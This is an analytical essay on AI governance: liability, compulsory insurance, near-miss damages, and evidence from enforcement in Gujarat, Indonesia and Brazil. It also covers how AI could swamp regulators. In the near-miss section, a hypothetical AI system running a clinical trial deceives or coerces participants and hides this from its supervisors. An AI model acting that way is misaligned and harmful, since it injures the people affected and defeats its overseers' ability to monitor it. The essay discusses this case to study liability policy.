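If an AI company with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, the expected loss to society is $1 billion. The company's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it can lose no more than its $10 billion. If valid claims succeed only half the time, and all the victims win or lose together, the company's expected loss drops to $50 million. (If the victims sued separately and half of them won, they would still bankrupt the company, so its expected loss would stay at $100 million.) The company would therefore lose money by buying a precaution that cost $200 million and removed the danger completely,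 even though the precaution would be well worth it to society. Becker's usual remedy for a low chance of punishment, a larger penalty, does not help, because the company has nothing more to lose.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence law, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. For example, a precaution might cost $60 million, cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, and be regarded by courts as proper care.

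| | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $560 million |
| Company under strict liability | $100 million | $110 million |
| Company under negligence law, if courts decide every case correctly | $100 million | $60 million |
| Company under negligence law, if valid claims succeed half the time | $50 million | $60 million |

The company takes the precaution only in the third row. Negligence law gives a company with limited assets a better incentive than strict liability does, but it needs courts that can recognise proper care and reliably punish its absence. Strict liability requires less of the courts, but in this example it doesn't change the company's behaviour.

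Trout examined whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could easily have paid. Many AI start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. Trout made these judgments in 2025, putting Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and growing fast, so Anthropic may be better able to pay now.

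Trout concluded that a lack of assets is not the industry's main problem. The race for market share probably does more to discourage safety work, and Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. That may well be right for accidents that cause $20 billion in harm, but that figure is a limit on insurance, and the harm could be far greater. A $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed the net assets of any of these companies.

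A rich company can also be judgment-proof in a particular country. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate defendants who can't pay from those who escape the lawsuit, and a foreign developer can fall between the two. If the company in the example keeps only $1 billion of its $10 billion where the victims' courts can seize it, and foreign courts won't help, its expected liability falls from $100 million to $10 million.

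### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, for the risk the company took.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each and $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

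The size of the award depends on the 0.2% risk estimate. If the jury chose 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to measure such a risk. Even with access to unpublished material, METR could offer only a best guess about Anthropic's models, and a jury would have to choose between the two sides' hired experts.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of this kind, and that regulators have to make theirs earlier and with less evidence. This is true, but a regulator can employ specialists and apply one method to every company, while two juries could reach very different figures for the same model.

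US law would also have to change. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, courts are wary of awards that far exceed the compensation (here by 200 to 1), and there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make these changes but that legislation is more likely to succeed. Legislators could also announce the rule in advance, without waiting for a case as courts must.

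*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, objects that it may be hard to find smaller harms that reliably signal a larger danger, and that such awards would give companies only a vague idea of what to fix. Weil himself worries that if near misses are rare, companies could run a catastrophic risk without ever facing a case that triggers the damages. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large ones. He would therefore tie the damages closely to whether the precautions that prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk, so the jury would have to answer another difficult technical question.

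### Compulsory insurance

Insurance premiums could make a company pay now for a distant risk. But companies with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The state therefore has to make insurance compulsory.

In the earlier example, full cover at a fair price would cost $1 billion. The company would then face the whole expected loss and go ahead only if the project was worth that much. Whether it would also take more care depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. If the insurer can, it will charge careful companies less. If it can't, a fully insured company has nothing at stake and, in Shavell's model, takes no care at all. Compulsory insurance could then make an accident more likely. The government could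 instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets, including some that could have paid for the expected harm.

Trout explains how insurers can act as private regulators. They can inspect a company, refuse cover until it adopts certain practices, charge more for greater risk and pay for safety research. Trout also acknowledges ways insurance can fail. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but states that the company did not fund the research.

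A badly designed insurance mandate might require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude the worst risks, which they would do. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer that is not a captive. The ordinary market would probably offer nothing much above $500 million, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual (an insurer they own together) and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a pool if the developers did not.

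The state would still have to enforce such a mandate. Officials would have to decide which developers it covers, check each policy for forbidden exclusions and confirm that the insurer could pay. They would also have to stop uninsured companies from operating, which comes close to a licensing regime. Weil, who also favours compulsory insurance, calls it "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. With only a few developers to check, the paperwork would be modest, but the government would have to be willing to shut down a major company for being uninsured.

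Car insurance suggests that some people will ignore even a simple mandate. When Shavell wrote in 1986, most US states required drivers to have insurance, yet some states also required coverage against uninsured drivers or ran funds to pay judgments that drivers could not pay.

Insurance also deals mainly with accidents. A developer can't insure itself against the consequences of an attack it carries out on purpose, and Trout writes, "Insurers will never replace the police." Trout also takes seriously the worry that effective private regulation could give the state less reason to build its own expertise.

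### The example of nuclear power

The closest precedent is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The act made insurance compulsory, clarified who would be liable and capped their liability. The government agreed to cover losses beyond the insurance. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the insurance.

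The pool's inspectors visit each plant, and operators of riskier plants pay a surcharge. According to Trout, the pool's ratings correlate with the federal nuclear regulator's reports. Insurers may have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

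Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the cost of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers are at least aware of catastrophic AI risk, though they have almost no loss data for it.

Nuclear insurance works alongside a powerful state. A federal regulator licenses and inspects the plants, and the government backs the losses that insurers won't cover. The maximum cover from the insurers' pool has not risen substantially since 1957, adjusted for inflation.

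Weil thinks the model is wrong for AI because the limit on liability leaves the public to bear the worst losses. That may be acceptable for nuclear plants, which regulators know how to make safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Trout thinks a high enough limit is less harmful, because beyond a certain level of damage companies probably can't do much more to improve safety. Trout also proposes that the government charge developers premiums for risks too large for private insurers. The premiums would work like a tax on danger, but officials would have to price the risks that insurers find hardest to estimate.

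### When courts are slow or captured

Delay reduces what a company expects to pay even if it loses. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats a $100 million payment due in ten years as about $39 million today. Courts can add interest to offset this, but a start-up may no longer exist by then. Victims who need money for medical care can't wait ten years, so they are likely to settle for less.

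A captured court, one that answers to the company or its political allies, does more damage. Once victims expect to lose, they stop suing, and the state loses a free way of detecting harm, which is what made liability attractive. A court that answers to the government could also use liability to punish companies the government dislikes. Weil's near-miss damages would be especially open to this abuse, because a judge could justify an award of billions with a small change in an estimate that nobody can check.

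Compulsory insurance has the same problem, because insurers set premiums according to the payments they expect to make. If courts upheld only one in ten valid claims, the fair premium in the example would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, and the insurer would have much less reason to inspect the companies it covers. Weak enforcement of liability can also make private standards less effective. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they accept private oversight, but a company that does not fear being sued would have little reason to accept.

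Victims might do better in the developer's home courts, if those courts accept the case and the victims can afford lawyers there. For AI legal services, Amir and colleagues suggest instead that an insurer pay victims according to a formula agreed in advance. Victims would not have to prove fault, and judges would have less to decide. But someone would still have to make the insurer honour the formula, and a company whose premiums did not rise with its accidents would have little reason to prevent them.

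## What happens to regulation in weak states

Few governments have enforced any rule on AI for long, so the best evidence on weak enforcement comes from older areas of regulation. Researchers in India, Indonesia and Brazil have studied rules that many people broke and measured what happened when enforcement changed. All three are functioning states whose agencies inspect and sometimes punish, but with too few officials or poor information. The studies therefore help show which step of enforcement fails when an agency is overstretched.

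### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

In the mid-1990s the Indian state of Gujarat had fewer than 150 technical officers to monitor more than 10,000 industrial plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 the state's High Court required each highly polluting plant to hire a private auditor, who would measure its emissions in three seasons a year and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

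The scheme's written rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Given that gap, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

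Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

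Towards the end of the study, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), and 73% of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants, calculated from the study's estimates.

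| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that the audits disclosed | 35% | 86% |

The last row is effectively the audit system's detection rate, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

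The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of the effect depends partly on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate roughly in half, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including those plants' records of past violations.

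The dirtiest plants had the most to fear because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants. The board could punish serious violators when it had evidence it trusted, so the main failure was in detection. Under the old system it hardly used the audits because it considered them unreliable. Industry went to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the board did not follow up on the reports.

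The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, since the plants received them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. False testing is not unique to Gujarat. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that vehicle emissions results also drop off sharply at the legal threshold. When the standard became stricter, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

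### Why more inspections changed little

The same researchers ran a second experiment with the board, this time on its own inspections. They roughly doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the plants' compliance rose only slightly, although Becker's model predicts that a higher chance of being caught deters violations.

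Most plants had installed the pollution controls that the board required, and the controls worked when the plants ran them, so a lack of equipment was not the reason. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* reports that the extra visits uncovered many more plants polluting at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times. The board penalised only the worst polluters, most of which it already knew about, so an average plant would have escaped a penalty even with daily inspections.

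The extra inspections improved detection, but the chance of a sanction stayed close to zero. Suppose inspectors find 20% of moderate violations and the board punishes 1% of those. The chance of punishment is then 0.2%, and doubling the detection rate raises it to only 0.4%. At that rate, a plant that cared only about the average outcome would still pollute unless the penalty was more than 250 times what it saved by polluting.

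Severe penalties were part of the problem. The board's main penalty was closing a plant, and officials were reluctant to do this over a modest violation. The researchers compare such closures to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred. Becker's argument for rare but heavy penalties treats the probability of punishment and its severity as separate choices. In Gujarat, however, the severity probably made punishment rarer. The researchers recommend smaller and more certain penalties, such as a charge on emissions.

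Fines can deter violations when companies expect to receive them. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a single fine for water pollution cut violations across a US state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant. An additional fine improved compliance substantially more than an additional inspection, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

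The Gujarat board's choice of which plants to visit also mattered. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be the dirtiest. In the researchers' simulations, visits chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. Random inspection would therefore have wasted much of a small inspectorate's time. But it can prevent favouritism, and could be the better choice for an agency whose inspectors use their discretion to collect bribes.

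Even so, the board knew little about what most plants emitted, because it judged a whole year from a couple of half-hour visits. Monitors that continuously send readings to the board would provide far more information. But Indian pollution limits refer to measurements taken in person, so the board might not be able to punish a plant based on the new data. Location checks on AI chips could have the same problem if the law did not specify what a missing signal proves.

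The results of the two Gujarat experiments are hard to reconcile fully. If the board already knew which plants polluted most, it is not obvious why better audits would have deterred them. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tested, is that an auditor spends about a day at the plant in each season and leaves a detailed written record, giving the board stronger evidence than a short inspection would.

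### Road audits in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested the effect of making an audit certain in 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a road with a government grant of typically $8,800. After the villages had won their grants but before they started building, Olken told a random selection of them that the national audit agency would definitely audit the project. The others faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

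To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, checked local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid in wages. They used this to estimate what each road had cost and compared the estimate with the village's accounts. They also built test roads to see how much material normally goes missing during construction. On average, 24% of the reported spending was unaccounted for.

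Guaranteeing an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing. Villages that scored better for paperwork in the auditors' reports tended to have less money missing, so the auditors were not simply incompetent or bribed. They found some problem in 90% of the villages they audited, but most of their findings were about procedure, such as a purchase without a receipt or bids that suppliers had made orally. These findings looked suspicious but did not prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Even with an audit rate of 100%, the chance of punishment was therefore much lower, because enforcement failed when someone had to judge the evidence and impose a sanction.

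The audits had some effect partly because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Olken estimates that an audit brought missing spending down to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years. Voters could punish an official on weaker evidence than a court would need, though they might also have punished an innocent one.

Some officials may have switched to corruption that the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. Across all the households surveyed, an average of 30% had such work. Olken thinks this suggests nepotism, though officials expecting an audit might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. AI rules could have a similar side effect if inspectors checked only part of what a company does.

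Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects. Sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40% but did not measurably reduce total theft. Villagers watched wages more closely, since they would have received that money themselves. They had less reason to check materials such as sand and gravel, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders otherwise steered the forms towards their supporters.

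A reanalysis by Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, is more favourable to public participation. It found that participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. Citizens may stop watching when they think the government is watching. If so, public complaints can partly replace a missing inspectorate but add little to one that already works. Complaints are likely to be most useful for harms that people can see and that affect them directly.

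### Satellites over the Amazon

Brazil's difficulty was the size of its part of the Amazon, which covers about 4.2 million square kilometres. Most of the clearing there is illegal, and officials can impose more effective penalties when they catch offenders in the act than when they arrive months later. In the 2000s the government introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite images to detect newly cleared land and sends the coordinates to enforcement officers almost immediately.

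The effect of enforcement on deforestation is hard to measure because officers go where clearing is worst, so strong enforcement and heavy clearing tend to appear together. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) addresses this by using variation in cloud cover. The satellites can't see through clouds, so a cloudy area produces fewer alerts and receives fewer visits. If clouds affect clearing in no other way once the analysis accounts for the weather, they work almost like a random cut in enforcement. The study compares municipalities from 2006 to 2016 and uses the number of fines as a sign that officers had been there.

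They estimated that halving monitoring and enforcement would increase deforestation in a municipality by 44% on average. They found no evidence that offenders had moved to neighbouring areas. The journal version, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), also concludes that monitoring and enforcement curbed deforestation. The study can't show whether enforcement worked because people feared being caught or because they had lost the machinery they needed to clear more land. They don't attribute the whole decline in Amazon clearing, nearly 85% in less than a decade, to satellites, because other policies also contributed.

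In Gujarat, extra inspections mostly found violations that the board would not punish, whereas in Brazil the alerts went to officers who could travel to the site and impose a penalty. The satellites made the search much cheaper, but the programme still depended on those officers and on political will. The Brazilian government's original budget proposal for 2020 would have cut funding for environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to 50%.

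Brazil also had the advantage that cleared land can't be moved. People clear the forest mainly to farm the land or to claim it, so they rarely abandon it at once, and officers have a reasonable chance of finding out who was responsible. A large data centre also stays in place, but a smuggled chip or a copied model is much easier to move before officers arrive.

### Laws that exist mainly on paper

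The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for adopting the look of a working institution without its function. The idea comes partly from biology, where a harmless snake may be safer because it resembles a venomous one. A government can win aid, investment or respect by creating an agency that looks like those of well-run countries, even if the agency does very little. Because the appearance already brings these rewards, the government is under less pressure to make the agency work.

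Gujarat's original audit scheme had many of the signs of mimicry. It had certified auditors, a standard report format and severe penalties, but many of the numbers in the reports were invented. Yet the board that ran it was also cutting off electricity to polluting factories. Mimicry can thus affect one part of an institution while another works, so it is risky to label a whole state this way. The scheme also became far more useful once the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

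Laws on digital harms have spread quickly. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) compiles 409 laws, proposals and policies on false or harmful online information, including deepfakes. The number of new measures rose from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025, and 151 of the 201 countries and territories covered had at least one binding law. The paper finds that enforcement can differ substantially from what the law provides, partly because institutions lack capacity. But it leaves the systematic recording of enforcement to future work, so its count shows how fast the laws have spread and much less about whether they work.

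Some of these measures gave authorities the power to decide what was true, and courts in India and Mongolia struck them down. The rulings were a sign of working courts, so these failures shouldn't count as evidence of a weak state.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries in the Global South often have formal authority over digital systems without the means to use it. Others own the infrastructure, and the companies have more engineers and lawyers than the regulator. A regulator may require a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has complied. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of particular agencies, but it is plausible. It also identifies a problem that mimicry does not explain, since even a sincere and well-staffed regulator may be unable to enforce its rules when the developer and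 its servers are abroad.

The evaluation framework by Prabhakar and colleagues comes closer to a direct test because it assesses both what a country's AI policies promise and whether they give institutions the mandates and resources to carry them out. India is by far the poorest of the eight jurisdictions covered, so the comparison reveals little about lower-income countries in general. The framework also evaluates policy documents, not how well they are enforced. The comparison does help distinguish weak regulation from mimicry. Japan's AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity, with no penalties for private companies. This may be weak regulation, but it isn't mimicry, because the law is openly limited to those measures.

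It is therefore reasonable to suspect that some AI laws in lower-income countries are isomorphic mimicry, but this evidence does not establish it. A new authority with three employees and no budget could be a façade, but it could also be a real agency in its first year or one that the finance ministry has underfunded. Rich states also legislate before they find the staff, as the EU countries that missed the deadline for naming their AI authorities show. If an authority still has no technical staff after several years, has never opened a case and continues to appear in speeches to investors, mimicry becomes the more likely explanation.

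A law that no one enforces can still have some value, because a later government that decides to pay for staff will already have the legal powers. It can also do harm if it leads to false certificates, which may be worse than none because buyers and officials who trust them stop looking for problems.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The finding about auditors probably transfers best to AI. An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to please that client, whether it runs a dye works or trains AI models. Duflo and colleagues point out that credit rating agencies face the same conflict in rich countries. Most of the US proposals that Narayanan and colleagues examined rely on independent auditors, so who chooses and pays them deserves as much attention as their qualifications.

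Measurement is a greater obstacle for AI. The back-checks worked because pollution limits are numbers and a second team could repeat the reading with the same equipment. Paying auditors differently can make them more honest, but no comparable instrument exists for measuring whether a frontier model is dangerous. METR's reviewers ran into this problem even with access to Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

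Frontier AI developers also differ from the plants in Gujarat's audit experiment. Gujarat's board regulated about 20,000 plants, and those in the experiment were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million of reported capital investment. The board had to choose which plants to visit, but it could shut any of them by cutting off the electricity. A regulator of frontier AI has perhaps ten developers to watch and could keep staff at each of them, so it would not have to search for violators in the same way. But these companies can outspend it in court and appeal directly to presidents. If a developer is abroad, the regulator may have no local facilities to disconnect.

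Most of these studies measure averages, which are a sensible way to judge policies on pollution or stolen road funds. People downstream benefit when a river becomes somewhat cleaner, even if many plants still break the law. Averages are much less useful for judging a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, because one remaining violator could be enough to cause it. The studies are therefore a better guide to regulating the thousands of businesses that use AI to screen job applicants or approve loans. These businesses are often small and local, and the harm they do adds up gradually.

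The regulators in Gujarat agreed to the experiments, Indonesia's audit agency carried out the promised audits, and Brazil's government was under international pressure to save the forest. The results show that an agency with limited capacity can improve considerably when those in charge want it to, or at least allow it. They are much less useful for understanding a case like the one CBS's sources describe at the US Commerce Department, where investigators already had suspects and say their superiors held them back.

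## How AI could weaken or strengthen enforcement

The regulators in Gujarat, Indonesia and Brazil had too few staff, but the number of factories, roads and forest clearings they had to watch did not multiply within a year or two. AI could give officials far more to do by making it much easier to break rules, file claims and attack computer systems. It could also help each official do more. Many claims about these effects are forecasts or theory, and the evidence behind them varies a great deal.

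### Enforcement swamping

A modest rise in violations can do disproportionate damage because the same enforcers must divide their attention among more offenders. Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy, called this swamping. Becker's formula takes the chance of punishment as given, but Kleiman (2005) argued in *When Brute Force Fails* that the chance falls as more people offend.

Suppose an agency can punish 10 violators a year. If a company gains $1 million by breaking a rule and the penalty is $4 million, breaking it is profitable on average when the chance of punishment is below 25%.

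| Violators in a year | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $4 million | No |
| 20 | 50% | $2 million | No |
| 40 | 25% | $1 million | Break-even |
| 50 | 20% | $0.8 million | Yes |
| 200 | 5% | $0.2 million | Yes |

With fewer than 40 violators, a company expects to lose money by breaking the rule. Above 40, each new violator lowers the risk for the others, so more companies break the rule until all of them do. The same agency, with the same budget and law, can therefore end up with near-total compliance or near-total violation, depending on how many companies were breaking the rule at the start.

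AI could push such a system past its tipping point by raising the gain from violations and increasing the number of companies that violate the rule whatever the risk. Suppose the rule covers 200 companies and 15 of them are committed violators. The chance of punishment is 67%, and the other 185 comply. AI then makes violations cheaper, perhaps by producing convincing false paperwork, which raises the gain to $1.6 million. Violating now pays whenever the chance of punishment is below 40%, so the tipping point drops from 40 violators to 25. With only 15 violators, the rule still holds. But if AI also raises the number of committed violators to 30, the chance of punishment falls to 33%, and the remaining 170 companies do better by violating too. Both changes are necessary in this example, because 30 violators would still have been below the original tipping point of 40.

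Restoring compliance takes much more enforcement capacity than maintaining it. The ability to punish 13 companies a year would have kept the 170 compliant, but once all 200 are violating, the agency has to be able to punish more than 80. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) likewise concluded that enforcement has more effect before an illicit market grows than afterwards.

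Kleiman also proposed a remedy that needs no extra staff. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), he imagines two people, Al and Bob, who can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty. The enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. The enforcer then announces that Al will be punished if both violate. Al now faces a certain $15 penalty for violating, so he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible target, so he complies too, and the enforcer never has to punish anyone. In theory, the same method works with a priority list of any length.

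An AI regulator could rank companies in the same way, but it would have to know whether the first company on the list had complied. The threat of a penalty must also be credible. In Kleiman's practical examples, a probation programme and a local crackdown on drug dealing, punishment can follow within days, whereas a large developer's lawyers could delay a penalty for years. Ranking also would not deter committed violators, who matter most under a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

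Real companies don't know exactly how many others are cheating, and many obey for reasons other than fear, so an actual collapse would probably be slower and less complete than in the example.

### More filings than officials can handle

The best evidence of a growing workload comes from services that have to answer whatever the public sends them. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. They found 84 cases in 11 of the countries, out of 2,288 candidate services. In 87% of these cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. Some German social courts largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

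The cases can't show how much of the growth AI caused, since Schmitz and colleagues selected them because someone had blamed AI. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) reports that requests for US federal records nearly doubled in five years, to 1.5 million in 2024, while the number of officers handling them stayed the same. It attributes part of the increase to automated requests from politically funded groups.

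*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that plaintiffs without lawyers filed 11.3% of them before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards. By the last quarter of fiscal 2025 the share was 22.3%. A separate study by MIT and the University of Southern California found AI-generated text in one in five complaints filed without a lawyer, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*.

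The total number of cases rose by only 2.9%, however, because lawyers filed slightly fewer. The mix of cases has therefore changed more than the number, though complaints written without a lawyer may take longer to screen. Complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than the others but were dismissed more often (61% compared with 54%). This is a mixed result for AI governance that relies heavily on liability, because more people can afford to sue but judges have to pick out the strong claims from a larger number of weak ones.

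Schmitz and colleagues call the strain so far moderate. They expect the greatest risk in services such as tax administration and courts, where a successful filing is worth money and complexity once discouraged people from filing. The quickest defences are fees, limits on submissions and in-person appointments. These usually work, but they deter poor people most and could deprive an enforcer of information. New York's agency for automated hiring relied on complaints to find violations, so a fee for complaining would have left it with even less information.

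There is much less evidence that AI has increased violations, as opposed to filings, beyond what inspectors can handle. Officials in Brazil have found AI-generated medical certificates in disability benefit claims, which shows that forgery has become easier but not how common it is.

Forgery matters because it weakens every inspection. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) gives the share of companies an inspector must audit to deter violations as

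p* = g / [d(g + f)]

where g is the gain, f the fine and d the chance that an audit uncovers a violation. If the fine is three times the gain and audits never miss anything, auditing a quarter of companies is enough. If false records fool half of the audits, the inspector has to visit half the companies. If they fool four out of five, the formula gives 125%, so even auditing everyone would fail. The paper uses the term capacity trap for a situation in which an inspector works as hard as possible and companies still do better to violate. How far AI has lowered d in real inspections is unknown.

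### Attacks on government systems

AI could also help people attack the computer systems that officials depend on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that the most important change by 2027 would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. It expected many hacking groups to use or adapt commercial and open models.

A forecast of attacks is weaker evidence than a count of them. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that models can hack into real organisations, but they happened during the companies' own tests, so they provide little evidence of how often criminals use AI against governments.

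Attacks could plausibly stop regulators from working, though none of this shows that they have. An intruder at a licensing agency could steal developers' trade secrets, expose whistleblowers or destroy evidence. Companies might also be less willing to give sensitive material to a regulator that had been hacked.

More attacks would also strain the police. If breaches doubled and the number of investigators stayed the same, each attacker's chance of punishment could fall by about half, as in Kleiman's model. That chance is already low for many serious attacks, because British courts can rarely punish hackers who work for a foreign government. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and it believed about 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

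### Staff and money

Industry can take skilled people away from regulators, but most of the evidence is about people agencies failed to hire. The EU's AI Office struggled to recruit at salaries far below those of AI companies. The US export control bureau lost a fifth of its staff, but there is no good evidence about how many went to work in AI. Governments can also cut their own staff much faster than companies can hire them away. The *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), by the FOIA Advisory Committee, a US panel on access to government records, cites deep staff cuts at 15 cabinet-level agencies under an administration that wanted fewer government employees.

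The argument about tax revenue is more speculative. Governments get much of their money from taxes on work, so they could lose revenue if AI replaced many workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use an economic model in which the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income, is

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly the taxable income from work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of income, roughly the long-run US figure, the ceiling is 46%. It falls to 26% if their share drops to 30%, and to under 10% if their share drops to 10%.

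If AI shifts income away from workers, governments can still tax whoever receives it. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment. They propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, collected by the country where the customer uses the AI. Cloud companies would verify how many tokens a developer had sold, apply a standard rate if they couldn't, and inspect the developer's system as a last resort. The tax would itself require capable enforcers, and how to tax models that companies run on their own hardware remains unsolved. The greater risk may be that profits end up where tax officials can't reach them.

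Lost revenue could also start a vicious circle in which evasion shrinks the budget for catching evaders. Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño (2026), in *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback*, studied this mathematically. In their model people copy those who do better, and tax revenue pays for enforcement. Suppose a fully compliant society catches an evader with a 10% chance each year and charges 12 years' tax. The expected penalty is 1.2 years' tax, so paying is cheaper. If compliance falls below 83%, the enforcement budget shrinks with it, the expected penalty drops below one year's tax, and evasion becomes cheaper. (The complete model also includes education and evaders who stop of their own accord.)

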